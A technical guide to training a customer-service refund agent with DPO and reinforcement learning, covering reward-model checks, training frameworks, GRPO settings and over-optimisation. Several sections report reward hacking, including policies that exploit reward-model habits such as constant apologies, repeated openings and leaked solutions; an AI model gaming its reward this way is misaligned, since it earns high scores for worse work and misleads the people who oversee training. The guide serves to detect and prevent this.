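Training on verified pairs worked better than training on six times as many unverified ones. On a second benchmark of 100 search tasks, the score rose from 23 to 29. Because the first benchmark has only 103 questions, each percentage has a margin of error of nearly 10 points, so the gain over the starting model is better supported than the ranking of the methods.

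The check also has no control, because the researchers did not rerun the agent from its original action. If the agent would have succeeded 20% of the time from that point anyway, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five reruns would succeed by luck. A team can fix this by running the original action as often as the alternatives and comparing the success rates.

For the refund agent, this method suits correcting the wrong lookup, because the team can restore the simulated shop to the moment before the call and check the result with code. It also suits improving tone, because raters who compare two possible next messages are already labelling alternatives at a shared decision point. The team can use their choices for DPO without fitting a reward model first.

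DPO on saved decisions is enough when a fault recurs at points the team can find and somebody can supply a better action. Once training has changed the agent, it reaches situations that the saved trajectories do not contain. Li and colleagues therefore collected fresh failures before each new round, and accuracy on the easiest questions stopped improving after the second round. Fresh rollouts with a reward are also necessary when success depends on how a series of decisions works together, such as how often an agent searches before it writes. Chen and colleagues use DPO first to prepare the agent, then apply reinforcement learning to complete trajectories.

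### Checks before training starts

A reward model's accuracy means little if the test pairs come from tasks in its training data, since it may have memorised the right refund. The team should hold out whole tasks and report false acceptances and false rejections separately. With 200 held-out pairs, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of 6 points.

The test data should also include raters who are absent from the training data, because a model can learn the habits of the ten people who labelled most of the data and still predict an eleventh person's choices poorly. The model's accuracy should be compared with the best that any model could achieve. If every pair divides raters 84 to 16, as in the earlier InstructGPT example, a model that always predicts the majority choice will match a new rater 84% of the time. Accuracy far below that leaves room for improvement, and accuracy far above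 it suggests that the test data have leaked into training.

To check for length bias, the team can score several attempts at the same task and correlate the scores with the number of tokens and tool calls. Some correlation is legitimate if raters also prefer longer attempts, so the team should compare it with the raters' own choices. A more direct test is to add two pointless lookups to a good trajectory. If the score rises, the agent will learn to make such lookups.

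The last check uses trajectories from the policy that the team is about to train. The team should have the reward model score a few hundred of them, then ask people to read the 50 with the highest scores and 50 chosen at random. The highest-scoring attempts matter most because training will make attempts like them more common. The team should also have some trajectories scored twice, since *OSReward* found that a judge sampling its answers with some randomness changed 6 to 9% of its verdicts on identical input. After a short trial run, reading the top 50 again will show whether high scores still indicate good work once the agent has started to adapt to the reward model.

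## Choosing the training software

A team that trains with DPO on saved preference pairs needs little more than a program that reads a file and updates the model. Reinforcement learning also needs software that lets the policy attempt tasks, use tools and receive scores while its weights keep changing. A training framework is the library that coordinates this work. Most frameworks offer GRPO or something close to it, so the algorithm is rarely the deciding factor. The choice depends more on how the team's agent will connect to the framework, how large the model is, and whether the framework can also train on human preferences.

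### The parts of a training framework

In the kettle case, the generation engine runs the current policy to produce messages and tool calls. Most frameworks rely on vLLM or SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models quickly. The environment executes the tool calls on that attempt's copy of the shop database and returns the results. If the agent can run arbitrary commands, as a coding agent can, the environment also needs a sandbox, an isolated container that limits the damage those commands can do. The reward service scores the finished attempt by running the verifier and, if the attempt passes, the reward model.

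The trainer collects scored trajectories and updates the policy's weights. Each weight usually takes up 2 bytes during generation but about 16 during ordinary training, which also stores gradients and the optimiser's running averages. After each update, weight transfer copies the new weights to the generation engine. A scheduler assigns work to machines and queues finished trajectories until the trainer is ready. Many frameworks use Ray, a general program for distributing Python code across a cluster, as the scheduler. According to the developers of OpenRLHF, an open framework released in 2023, generation takes up 80% of RLHF's running time, so a faster trainer alone could save at most a fifth of the time.

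The trainer needs the exact tokens that the policy generated and the probability it gave each one, but an agent program usually handles only text. Converting the text back can give different tokens. For example, a policy might generate "refund" as "ref" and "und", while the standard conversion produces a single token. The trainer would then adjust the probability of a token that the policy never chose. *LOONGSAGE* (2026) describes a Baidu framework that avoids this by storing the original tokens. The framework also stores a mask that excludes tool results from the update and records which version of the policy generated each token.

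Long tasks cause a related problem. Many agents shorten their history by replacing earlier messages with a summary, so later actions depend on text that differs from the recorded trajectory. *MOLT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) handles this with a small server between the agent and the generation engine. When a request no longer begins with the recorded tokens, the server starts a new segment. All segments of an attempt share its reward, which counts only once.

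Baidu's framework also splits trajectories this way, but it does not train on work that an agent delegates to a sub-agent, because researchers have not settled how to divide the reward between agents. If the shop's agent delegated refunds to a sub-agent, training would leave out the refund decisions, which matter most.

### Connecting the agent

In OpenRLHF, the team connects a multi-turn agent by writing two functions, `reset` and `step`. For the refund agent, `reset` would load a fresh copy of the shop database and return the customer's first message. The policy writes a reply, and OpenRLHF passes the text to `step`. If the text contains a tool call, the shop's code runs it and returns the result as feedback. If the text is a message to the customer, the code returns a simulated customer's answer. The policy continues from there.

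Each call to `step` also returns a reward and a flag showing whether the attempt is over. After the order lookup, the reward would be 0 and the attempt would continue. After the closing message, the code would compare the database with the expected result, call the reward model if the refund was correct, and return the final reward.

`step` also returns a score from 0 to 1, which OpenRLHF can use to discard tasks that the policy always solves or always fails. This filter can discard useful attempts when human preferences are part of the reward. For example, if the score records only whether the code checks passed, and all eight attempts at the kettle case pass, the filter discards them even though the reward model may have given them clearly different scores for tone. The shop should turn the filter off or base it on the combined reward.

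TRL, Hugging Face's training library, requires less code. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments*, the team writes a class with a `reset` function and one function per tool. The trainer creates a copy of the class for each attempt and runs the conversation itself. It makes every function in the class available to the policy as a tool, except `reset` and those whose names begin with an underscore. A scoring function called `check_refund` would therefore become a tool that the agent could call to test its answer, unless it were renamed `_check_refund`.

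The length limit can also cause problems because it covers the whole conversation, including tool results. The default is usually between 256 and 1,024 tokens, far too few for the hardest multi-turn trajectories in Plan-RewardBench. A team that keeps the default could cut off most attempts before they reach the refund.

Both methods require the team to rebuild its agent so that the framework controls the conversation. The team can instead leave the agent as it is and redirect its model calls. OpenRLHF includes an example that runs the policy behind a local server with the same interface as OpenAI's, and Molt, a framework by Hu and colleagues, accepts both OpenAI and Anthropic clients. The agent sends its requests to the new address and returns a reward at the end. Hugging Face's *Coding Agent Training with TRL (Pi)* describes a similar approach for an existing coding agent, using an experimental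 trainer.

Redirecting the calls usually works better for an agent already deployed, since the policy then trains inside the program customers will use. The `reset` and `step` route makes more sense for a new agent, or when the team wants full control over each turn. Either way, the team should first run about a hundred attempts without updating the policy. It can then compare the rewards with those from its original code and confirm that no two attempts share a database.

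### What each framework covers

On 31 March 2026, Hugging Face published a table comparing TRL with eight alternatives. TRL's own developers made the table, and some of it is out of date. It lists OpenRLHF as unable to train models that read images, but OpenRLHF added support for this in April. It also rates OpenRLHF's infrastructure burden as high because OpenRLHF requires Ray. OpenRLHF does need Ray for reinforcement learning, but its published command for training a reward model runs without it.

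The table listed verl, PRIME-RL and Tinker as having no ready-made preference training. At the time, verl had more GitHub stars than TRL (20,200 against 17,800), so an agent framework's popularity doesn't guarantee that it covers the human-feedback steps. verl now lists DPO for an offshoot that trains multimodal models, and a recipe for a self-play preference method, but it still lists no standard DPO trainer among its main features.

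The comparison below updates Hugging Face's ratings from the frameworks' current documentation. The entries for PRIME-RL and Tinker are Hugging Face's from March.

| Framework | Preference pairs | Reward-model training | Multi-turn agents | Hardware burden | Scale | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | DPO and others | Yes | Yes, with GRPO | Low; one GPU is enough | Several machines, but no built-in way to split a layer across GPUs | Version 1.12; stable core |
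| OpenRLHF | DPO and two variants | Yes | Yes | High for reinforcement learning | 70 billion parameters and above | Version 0.11.2 |
| Molt | No | No | Yes | Needs Ray; a recipe for a 4-billion model uses eight GPUs | Tested at 753 billion | New in 2026 |
| verl | No standard trainer | Uses reward models but lists no trainer for them | Yes | Very high; Ray plus a generation engine | 671 billion, on hundreds of GPUs | Version 0.9.1 |
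| PRIME-RL | No | Not rated | Partly; tied to its developer's collection of environments | High; separate generation server | Large clusters | Frequent changes, no promise of stability |
| Tinker | Building blocks only | Building blocks only | Building blocks only | Low; the provider runs the GPUs | Large models, but only with small added weights | Hosted service |

TRL covers the most methods and is the easiest to start with. Its stable core follows semantic versioning, so changes that break existing code wait for a new major version. Hugging Face's *TRL* package page now shows KTO, which learns from single outputs labelled good or bad, in the main package. But the *TRL* documentation for version 1 marks PPO as experimental, and experimental features may change or disappear without notice. A team that wants to follow InstructGPT's original sequence may therefore prefer OpenRLHF, where PPO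 is the default.

Molt is in effect a separate program for reinforcement learning, with its own commands, although OpenRLHF's documentation describes it as a new backend. Its main advantage is its small codebase. The whole path from rollout to update takes about 9,200 lines of Python, compared with 25,000 for slime and 62,000 for verl. Implementing one published change to the policy loss took 34 lines. Molt also loads models directly in Hugging Face's format, so the more than 60 model families its trainer supports need no conversion.

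verl and slime reach the largest models through Megatron, NVIDIA's library for dividing a model across many GPUs. Megatron rebuilds each model from its own layers, so every new model family needs conversion code. verl also has a simpler trainer that avoids this, supports several generation engines, and runs on NVIDIA, AMD and Ascend chips. Its developers describe verl's interface for custom agents as a loop that requests model responses and gets feedback from the environment. slime supports fewer combinations, pairing Megatron with SGLang, and can train existing coding agents. It suits teams whose model already has conversion code.

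According to *LOONGSAGE*, AReaL generates and trains at the same time by default and can interrupt a long attempt and resume it after an update. It therefore suits tasks whose duration varies widely. Agent Lightning keeps the agent outside the trainer and captures its model calls through a gateway, while a trainer based on verl trains the model. It is a good fit for a team that does not want to change its agent's code.

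NVIDIA's NeMo RL trains the policy, and its NeMo Gym supplies the environments. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) describes a part of NeMo Gym that runs complete attempts at a task as a web service. The trainer submits a task and receives a trajectory and a reward, so containers can run on ordinary servers while GPUs do the training. The service works with verl as well as NeMo RL. It also runs on shared university and company clusters that forbid Docker, the usual container software.

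Zhang and colleagues contrast this with SkyRL-Agent, the part of SkyRL that handles agents. It accepts different agent programs but manages their attempts inside the training loop, which makes it harder to switch trainers later. Prime Intellect's PRIME-RL is a reasonable choice when the company's collection already includes a suitable environment.

Tinker suits a team that has no GPUs but is willing to write its own training loop. The team's code specifies the computations, and the service runs them. A shop would have to check that it may send customers' conversations to an outside provider. Leaving Tinker became easier in August 2026, when verl's developers released VeRL-Tinker, which runs the same style of loop on GPUs that the team controls.

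Developers' descriptions of rival frameworks need checking. Zhang and colleagues say that Agent Lightning ties rollouts to training, whereas *LOONGSAGE* describes it as separating the agent from the trainer. Hu and colleagues write that OpenRLHF cannot split a layer's calculations across GPUs, but OpenRLHF's current documentation includes a setting for this.

### Measured speeds

In synchronous training, every attempt must finish before the policy updates, so one four-minute customer conversation can hold up hundreds that took thirty seconds. Asynchronous training keeps generating attempts while the policy updates, so some attempts come from a slightly older policy, which can affect learning.

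Much of the remaining delay comes from answers varying in length. Chikhi, Zuin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to predict the length of each answer. Their scheduler groups prompts by predicted answer length, then alternates between short and long groups so that the trainer receives a steady supply of answers.

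| Source | Comparison | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Asynchronous against synchronous Molt | 1.5-billion-parameter model, 16 GPUs, 12,000 updates | 68.55 against 164.77 hours, or 2.40 times as fast |
| *LOONGSAGE* | Asynchronous training against generation and training in turn on shared GPUs | Steady running, after start-up | Up to 1.40 times as fast |
| Hu and colleagues | Molt against slime | 30-billion-parameter model, 16 H100 GPUs, both asynchronous | 461 against 502 tokens per second per GPU |
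| Chikhi and colleagues | Complete system against verl | Qwen3 models, Ascend 910B3 chips | Up to 62.5% less time per iteration |
| verl | New synchronous trainer in version 0.8 | Multimodal training, 128 GPUs | Up to 2 times as fast |

The first two results differ partly because the teams used different baselines. Hu and colleagues describe synchronous training as two groups of GPUs that take turns, so one group is always idle. If generation takes *a* seconds and training takes *b*, taking turns needs *a* + *b* seconds, while overlapping them needs only the larger of the two. Overlap alone can therefore at most double the speed. Hu and colleagues attribute the rest of the 2.40-fold gain to no longer waiting for slow attempts. Accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was nearly the same after 6,000 updates, at 48.80% and 48.91%.

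In Baidu's baseline, all the GPUs switched between generation and training, so no group sat idle. Suppose the whole cluster needs 80 seconds to generate and then 20 to train, for a total of 100. If the team instead gives 80% of the GPUs to generation and 20% to training, and speed is proportional to the number of GPUs, each part takes 100 seconds, so running them at the same time saves nothing. Any gain has to come from less waiting and more efficient generation on fewer GPUs. A team that already shares its GPUs should therefore expect less than a 2.40-fold gain.

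Molt took 119.4 seconds per step and slime took 109.5, a small and uncertain difference given that slime's time had a standard deviation of 10.3 seconds across three runs. Chikhi and colleagues' scheduling method by itself reduced iteration time by only 10.9%, so most of their system's advantage over verl presumably came from its other parts. verl may also perform differently on NVIDIA chips.

A single setting can matter more than the choice of framework. Molt supports speculative decoding, in which a small predictor drafts several tokens and the main model checks them at once. For a 35-billion-parameter model, this cut generation time from 329 to 64 seconds, not counting the other stages of training. The developers of each system made all these measurements themselves, so a team should time a few dozen updates on its own task before it commits to a framework.

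### One GPU and 5,000 preference pairs

This team should use TRL and DPO. An 8-billion-parameter model would need about 128 GB of memory for ordinary training, more than most single GPUs have. LoRA reduces the memory needed by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices. QLoRA also compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits each, or about 4 GB in total. The added weights and the text being processed take more memory, especially with long trajectories. A tutorial listed in Hugging Face's documentation covers RLHF for a 20-billion-parameter model on one 24 GB consumer GPU.

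Pairs of alternative next actions fit TRL's format well. The conversation so far goes in the prompt column, and the two actions go in the "chosen" and "rejected" columns. Complete trajectories are harder to use because the team must mask the tool results. If the team holds out 500 pairs for testing and processes 32 at a time, one pass over the rest takes about 141 updates, which is short enough to repeat with several settings.

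The team can also train a reward model on the same pairs in TRL and have it rank the agent's alternative replies before the team has the hardware for reinforcement learning.

### A tool-using agent on eight GPUs

OpenRLHF best fits the refund agent at this size because one package can train the reward model on the raters' preference pairs and then train the agent against it. Its published PPO example starts from an 8-billion-parameter policy and places the policy, value network, reward model and reference model on the same eight GPUs. It generates responses with four engines of two GPUs each. Switching to GRPO removes the value network, which frees memory for longer conversations.

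The team should begin with this shared, synchronous mode, which OpenRLHF's developers recommend as the most stable. If slow conversations still delay training once the agent is improving, the team can try the asynchronous mode.

A batch of 64 tasks with eight attempts each needs 512 copies of the shop. An in-memory database is enough for a refund agent, so the copies use few computing resources. A coding agent would need 512 containers, and the team would probably have to move them to separate servers.

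Molt is a good alternative if the agent already uses OpenAI's or Anthropic's software and the team has trained its reward model elsewhere. Its recipe for a 4-billion-parameter model uses four GPUs for training and four for generation. TRL would also work, but the team should not save memory by choosing a model that is too small. In Hugging Face's tests with the word game Wordle, a 1.7-billion-parameter model improved but could not win consistently, while a 20-billion-parameter model could.

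### A very large model on a cluster

Training all the weights of a 753-billion-parameter model takes about 12 TB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter. That would fill 150 GPUs of 80 GB each before the model processed any text. Molt's recipe for GLM-5.2, a model of this size, uses 256 GPUs for training alone.

verl is the safer starting point when it supports the model. It has handled models of 671 billion parameters, and many companies use it. Hu and colleagues ran Molt on GLM-5.2 for only 28 updates, during which the reward stayed level. That run is evidence that the software works at this scale, but not that the model learns. A smaller run is more encouraging, with a 30-billion-parameter tool agent rising from 46% to 66% on mathematics between updates 50 and 1,450. Molt becomes the better choice when the team plans to change the algorithm, or when verl would need new conversion code.

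Although verl lacks preference training, the team can train a small reward model with TRL or OpenRLHF and have verl call it during reinforcement learning. The reward model and the policy don't need the same software, since InstructGPT showed that a reward model can be far smaller than its policy. If the team wants to run DPO on the large model itself, however, it will have to write that part or choose another framework.

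### Rater identity in the data

None of this software corrects for who the raters are. OpenRLHF's reward-model command, for example, lets users specify columns for the chosen and rejected outputs, but not one for the rater. If one person judged 500 pairs and another judged 10, the first supplies 50 times as many training examples, and the finished reward model contains no record of this imbalance.

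The team should therefore store a pseudonymous rater ID with every judgement, along with the rater's group and the time. The standard loss ignores these columns, so adding them does not by itself change training. But without the ID, the team cannot later hold out whole raters, compare groups or give their judgements different weights.

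## Running the reinforcement learning

Once the framework can run the refund agent and score its attempts, training repeats the same step many times. Amazon's general agent stage took 68 steps, and the speed test of Molt ran for 12,000 updates. Mistakes in this step are easy to miss because the software usually keeps running and the reward may even rise.

### One training step

The framework draws a batch of tasks, including the cracked kettle. For each task it opens several fresh copies of the shop, and the current policy makes one attempt in each copy while a simulated customer answers its messages. Code and the reward model score the finished attempts. The trainer converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each attempt was than the others at the same task. It then makes the tokens in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse attempts less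 probable. The framework sends the new weights to the generation engine, and the next batch begins.

The simulated customer affects what the agent learns, and chatbots trained to be helpful play customers unrealistically. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested one fixed agent on a customer-service benchmark. It completed 63.6% of tasks with real users, but 82.4% to 84.4% with simulated ones, depending on which of three frontier models played the user. They then trained a smaller model on human conversations to play users who keep requirements to themselves, change their demands or ignore questions. Agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when both were tested with nine simulated users they had not met in training. All nine were models, so the gain with real customers is unknown.

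### From scores to advantages

Suppose the policy makes four attempts at the kettle case. All four pay the refund correctly, and the reward model scores how the agent treated the customer. GRPO computes each attempt's advantage from its score *r*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

The scores below have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.235.

| Attempt | Score | Difference from mean | Advantage |
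|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why it needs the photo | 0.9 | +0.4 | +1.71 |
| Asks for the photo without a reason | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.43 |
| Asks for the order number twice | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.43 |
| Closes with a curt message | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.85 |

An attempt's advantage depends only on how its score compares with the others in its group. An attempt that scores 0.4 becomes less likely here, but would become more likely in a group that averaged 0.3. If all four attempts scored 0.4, every advantage would be zero and the kettle case would add nothing to the update.

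This waste can be large. Chang and colleagues had the policy for Amazon's search agent attempt each candidate question eight times. It never solved 15.5% of the questions and always solved 31.4%. They trained only on questions it had solved one to three times. They had already removed questions it could answer with its tools switched off, because training on those would have rewarded it for not searching.

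A learned reward has the opposite problem, because its scores are almost never exactly equal. Scores of 0.54, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.48 give the same four advantages as those in the table, since dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gaps. If those gaps are only noise in the reward model, the policy learns from them as strongly as it would from real differences in quality. Chang and colleagues therefore subtracted the mean but skipped the division, because their search judge did not always give the same answer the same score. In two runs that differed only in this step, the one without the division led at every matched evaluation. Its held-out pass rate ranged from 55.8% to 64.8%, compared with 49.7% to 58.7% for the run with the division. OpenRLHF offers this variant as `dr_grpo`, and the shop should try it for tone.

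### When PPO's value network earns its cost

For an 8-billion-parameter policy, a value network of the same size adds about 128 GB of training memory. However, an accurate value network directs the penalty at the step that went wrong, such as the lookup with the swapped digits. It also lets the policy learn from a single attempt, because training compares that attempt with the network's prediction rather than with other attempts.

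The extra network is therefore most useful when attempts are long and expensive, or when the team cannot restore the environment for a second try. The same is true when long histories are split into uneven pieces, which is the reason Wolfe quotes for GLM-5.2's return to PPO. GRPO is the better first choice for refund conversations, because they are short and the simulated shop resets instantly.

A newer option, *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), makes one attempt per task and compares it with the average of the whole batch, so it needs neither a value network nor a group. This saves computation but gives a success on an easy task as much credit as one on a hard task. A variant that handled mismatched data by masking individual tokens collapsed near update 1,200, too late for a short trial to reveal the instability.

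### Which tokens count

Without PPO's clipping and the KL penalty, the loss for one attempt is:

$$L = -\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t} \sum_t m_t\, \rho_t\, A_t$$

Here *A* is the advantage, which in GRPO is the same for every token of the attempt. The mask *m* is 1 for tokens that the policy generated and 0 for everything else. The ratio *ρ* is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the version of the policy that generated it.

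Suppose a kettle attempt contains 3,000 tokens and the policy wrote 600 of them. Without the mask, the other 2,400 would make up four-fifths of the update, and after enough successful attempts the agent might begin to write the customer's replies. Before the first run, the team should print one attempt with the masked tokens greyed out, because a mask that is off by one message doesn't raise an error.

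Dividing each attempt's loss by its number of unmasked tokens gives every attempt equal weight. Chang and colleagues kept this division because their search trajectories ran from 30,000 to 100,000 tokens, and the longest would otherwise have dominated the update. However, it penalizes each token in a long failure less than each token in a short one, so the team should check whether failures are getting longer.

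The unmasked tokens must be exactly those that the policy generated. Frameworks such as Baidu's avoid the conversion problem by storing tokens, but Chang and colleagues warn of two other problems. Reapplying the chat template, which marks who is speaking, can silently change earlier turns. Helper code may also repair a malformed tool call, so that the trainer rewards text the policy did not generate.

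Even with identical tokens and weights, the generation engine and the trainer can calculate slightly different probabilities. *Let It Flow* (2025), on an open agent called ROME, leaves out tokens for which the two probabilities differ too much. In Amazon's model, the probabilities could also differ because the model activates only some of its internal sub-networks for each token, and the two programs could activate different ones. Chang and colleagues recorded which sub-networks were used during generation and used the same ones in training.

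### Attempts that fail for other reasons

An attempt can fail for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as a container not starting or the verifier timing out. Scoring it 0 distorts the whole group. If a fifth attempt at the kettle case crashes and scores 0, the mean falls to 0.4, so the two attempts that scored 0.4 are no longer penalised. The crashed attempt receives the largest penalty, −1.38, even though its messages may have been good.

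Chang and colleagues label such attempts "aborted" and remove them before computing advantages. The ROME team also starts a replacement from the same initial state, which keeps the batch full.

The team should not excuse the policy's own mistakes in this way. *Let It Flow* also discards attempts with repeated illegal tool calls, but *Maco-RL* (2026) supports punishing them. In that project, a model judge penalised invalid tool use too lightly, which contributed to repeated reward collapses in one agent environment. The Maco-RL team tightened its checks, shortened the attempts and ended any attempt at its first malformed call, with a reward of zero. Training then stayed stable from step 170 to step 270, but the three changes were made together, so their separate effects are unknown.

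Automatic retries can repeat a command that has already worked. If the shop's software repeated a refund call because the confirmation got lost, it could pay the customer twice, and the verifier would count the error against the agent. Amazon's system avoids this by repeating a command only if the error proves that the command never started.

### Data from an older policy

In asynchronous training, an attempt's staleness is the number of updates made since the attempt began. Synchronous training has a little staleness too. For example, OpenRLHF's example script collects 1,024 answers and uses them in eight updates of 128, so the last update learns from answers that are seven updates old.

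The ratio *ρ* corrects for this. If the policy gave a tool call a probability of 20% when it generated the call and gives it 40% now, the call counts double because the current policy would choose it twice as often. Over a whole trajectory, however, the correction can become useless. If each of 1,000 tokens is now 1% less likely, the product of their ratios is about 1/23,000, and the attempt has almost no effect on the update. *Let It Flow* takes the geometric mean of the ratios instead, which here is 0.99. It caps this weight at 1 and applies it only to unsuccessful attempts.

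Correction works best when combined with a limit on the age of attempts. According to *ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026), many systems let the generating policy lag by only one version, which leaves GPUs waiting for slow attempts. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) accept attempts up to eight steps old in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a method that records the policy version for every token. It masks stale tokens and drops the whole attempt only if too few fresh ones remain, so a long attempt isn't discarded just because its opening is old.

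Ignoring staleness can ruin a run. In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), an AI agent reproduced a published experiment on staleness with models of two sizes. At both sizes, the policy trained without a correction for staleness collapsed once staleness passed a threshold, while the corrected policy remained stable. Reusing old samples to save time is risky for the same reason. When Tian and colleagues put a fixed share of the previous step's samples back into each batch, a 4-billion-parameter model learned mathematics more slowly and ended up worse at it.

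*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up while an attempt is running from the lag while it waits for the trainer. The shop should log both. A long wait means the generators are producing more than the trainer can use, so moving GPUs to training will help. Moving them won't help if the lag comes from attempts that take too long to run.

### The settings that matter

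| Setting | Amazon, general agent | Amazon, search agent | Amazon, RLHF | OpenRLHF example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | GRPO | GRPO, mean only | GRPO | PPO |
| Policy learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Tasks × attempts per step | 48 × 64 | 32 × 16 | 768 × 5 | 1,024 × 1 |
| Updates per batch | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| KL weight | Not reported | 0.001 | Not reported | 0.01 |
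| Length limit in tokens | 32,000 | 32,000 per turn, 128,000 in total | 30,000 | 1,024 for the prompt and 1,024 for the answer |

OpenRLHF's script trains a model to give single answers, so two of its settings will not work for the refund agent. GRPO needs more than one attempt per task, and a conversation with tool results needs a higher length limit.

Without a KL penalty, the entropy of Amazon's search agent, a measure of how random its word choices are, rose from 0.72 to 1.12. A penalty weight as small as 0.001 held it to 0.94, and validation results also improved. A weight copied from another project is only a first guess, because the same weight restrains the policy less when rewards are larger.

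The learning rate sets the size of each update. Amazon, in all its agent stages, and Baldo and colleagues used rates between 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁶, so 1 × 10⁻⁶ is a sensible starting value. In OpenRLHF's example, the value network's learning rate is 18 times the policy's, presumably so that the network's predictions keep up as the policy's behaviour changes.

Group size matters most for hard tasks. If the policy succeeds with probability *p*, a group of *G* attempts contains both successes and failures with probability:

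$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If the policy solves a task 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 34% with four attempts, 57% with eight, 81% with 16 and 99.9% with 64. Large groups are practical when the environment takes little compute to run, as the shop's database does. Once the policy solves most tasks, adding tasks to each batch usually helps more than enlarging the groups.

The length limit should leave room for nearly all the successful attempts in a trial run. Trajectories in Amazon's general agent stage grew from about 14,000 to 16,500 tokens, well within the limit. If many attempts do reach the limit, the team has to decide how to treat them. Chang and colleagues excluded them from the loss in the reasoning and coding stages, but gave a search attempt a reward of −0.1 if it used up its budget without an answer. Excluding attempts is fairer when the limit is too tight, but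 a penalty is better when the agent is taking longer than it needs to.

### When the reward rises and the work gets worse

Over-optimisation begins when the learned reward keeps rising while people's opinion of the output falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a version of this in 2022. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts, they optimised against one reward model and measured quality with a second, "gold" one. The gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the first model's score continued to rise. The gold model was itself synthetic, so the experiment does not show when human raters would have changed their minds. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the curve as:

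$$R_{\text{gold}} = d_0 + d_1\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}} - d_2\,\mathrm{KL}$$

KL measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The original study fitted this form to picking the best of several answers and a slightly different one to reinforcement learning. In both, quality rises and then falls. With *d₁* at 1 and *d₂* at 0.1, quality peaks at a KL of 25 and returns to its starting level at 100. Between those values, the model gets worse but still beats the original, so a team can easily overlook the decline.

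*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) derives the same two terms for human ratings and estimates them before any training. The method needs items that at least two people have rated. On summaries, translations and stories, it predicted the gain better than a forecast without the second term, but the paper tests it only up to a KL of 0.10, roughly the change that lifts one answer's probability from 10% to 26%. A team can use it to identify a reward model that will bring little benefit even at first, but not to predict when a long run will turn bad.

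The best recent evidence on what happens as training continues comes from Baldo and colleagues, most of them at the healthcare company Sword Health. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model as a counsellor, using a reward model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists. Over 200 training steps, the reward kept rising, but the score on MindEval, a benchmark of whole counselling conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. In a second experiment, on creative writing, the benchmark score fell from 58.9 to 54.8. Language models judged both benchmarks, so the scores don't measure human opinion.

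The outputs still make the decline believable. By the end, about 60% of the counsellor's replies began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic". A single reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, so a rater who sees one reply at a time has no reason to mark it down.

Longer conversations did not prevent this. When the model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient and was rewarded with the average of their scores, its MindEval score again rose and then fell. The researchers also tried retraining the reward model, adding about 15,000 pairs that targeted the exploited habits to the original 30,000. Accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and the policy found mostly different habits to exploit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining slows the problem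 but helps less each time. It also cites a study in which generative reward models that reasoned before scoring did better on test data than those that did not, but often did worse once a policy was trained against them.

Watching for new habits during training did help. Every five steps, a language model read 32 recent attempts and looked for patterns that seemed to earn higher scores from the reward model. It could add one written penalty at a time, and a second model deducted 0.5 from the reward for each penalty that applied. With this method, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The method requires an extra model judgement on every attempt, and it can penalise a habit only after the habit has appeared.

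There is less evidence on agents that use tools. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate screens, describes one project that trains its reward model on the current policy's own attempts, but calls the robustness of such reward models under long training an open problem. Apologising is an obvious way for a support agent to exploit its reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a run that collapsed because the reward model had learned to score apologies highly and the policy apologised constantly.

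The shop should therefore save checkpoints and have raters compare each one with the starting model, without knowing which is which. At ten minutes a comparison and 20 dollars an hour, 100 comparisons at each of three checkpoints cost about 1,000 dollars. The margin of error for each checkpoint is about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious decline. The shop should release the checkpoint that raters like best, even if a later one has a higher reward. Scoring responses to new prompts with the same reward model, as Amazon did during its RLHF stage, can't replace this check, because the reward model would make the same mistakes on them.

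### Reading the logs

A single curve is not enough to diagnose a training run. In Amazon's search stage, the number of tool calls per attempt fell and then climbed again, which could have meant that the agent was making unnecessary calls. But the success rate among attempts with more than 45 calls rose from 24% to 43%, so the agent had learned to search longer when that helped. A sudden rise in reward can be a bad sign. In one early run, *Maco-RL* found that 43% of the rewarded attempts on one set of coding tasks had exploited leaked solutions. For each symptom below, the team should read a few dozen trajectories before changing a setting.

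| Symptom in the logs | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reward stays flat and most groups have equal scores | Tasks are too easy or too hard | Select tasks again with the current policy, or enlarge the groups |
| Reward rises but raters prefer an earlier checkpoint | Over-optimisation | Return to that checkpoint, raise the KL weight and collect new comparisons |
| Reward jumps within a few steps | A leak or a gap in the verifier | Read the highest-scoring attempts, close the gap and restart from before the jump |
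| Most replies share an opening or an apology | A habit that the reward model favours | Penalise the habit and add pairs that differ only in it |
| More attempts reach the length limit | Limit too low, or padding | Raise the limit if the extra steps help, and penalise length if they don't |
| Entropy climbs without better validation results | Noisy rewards or too little KL penalty | Stop dividing by the standard deviation, or raise the KL weight |
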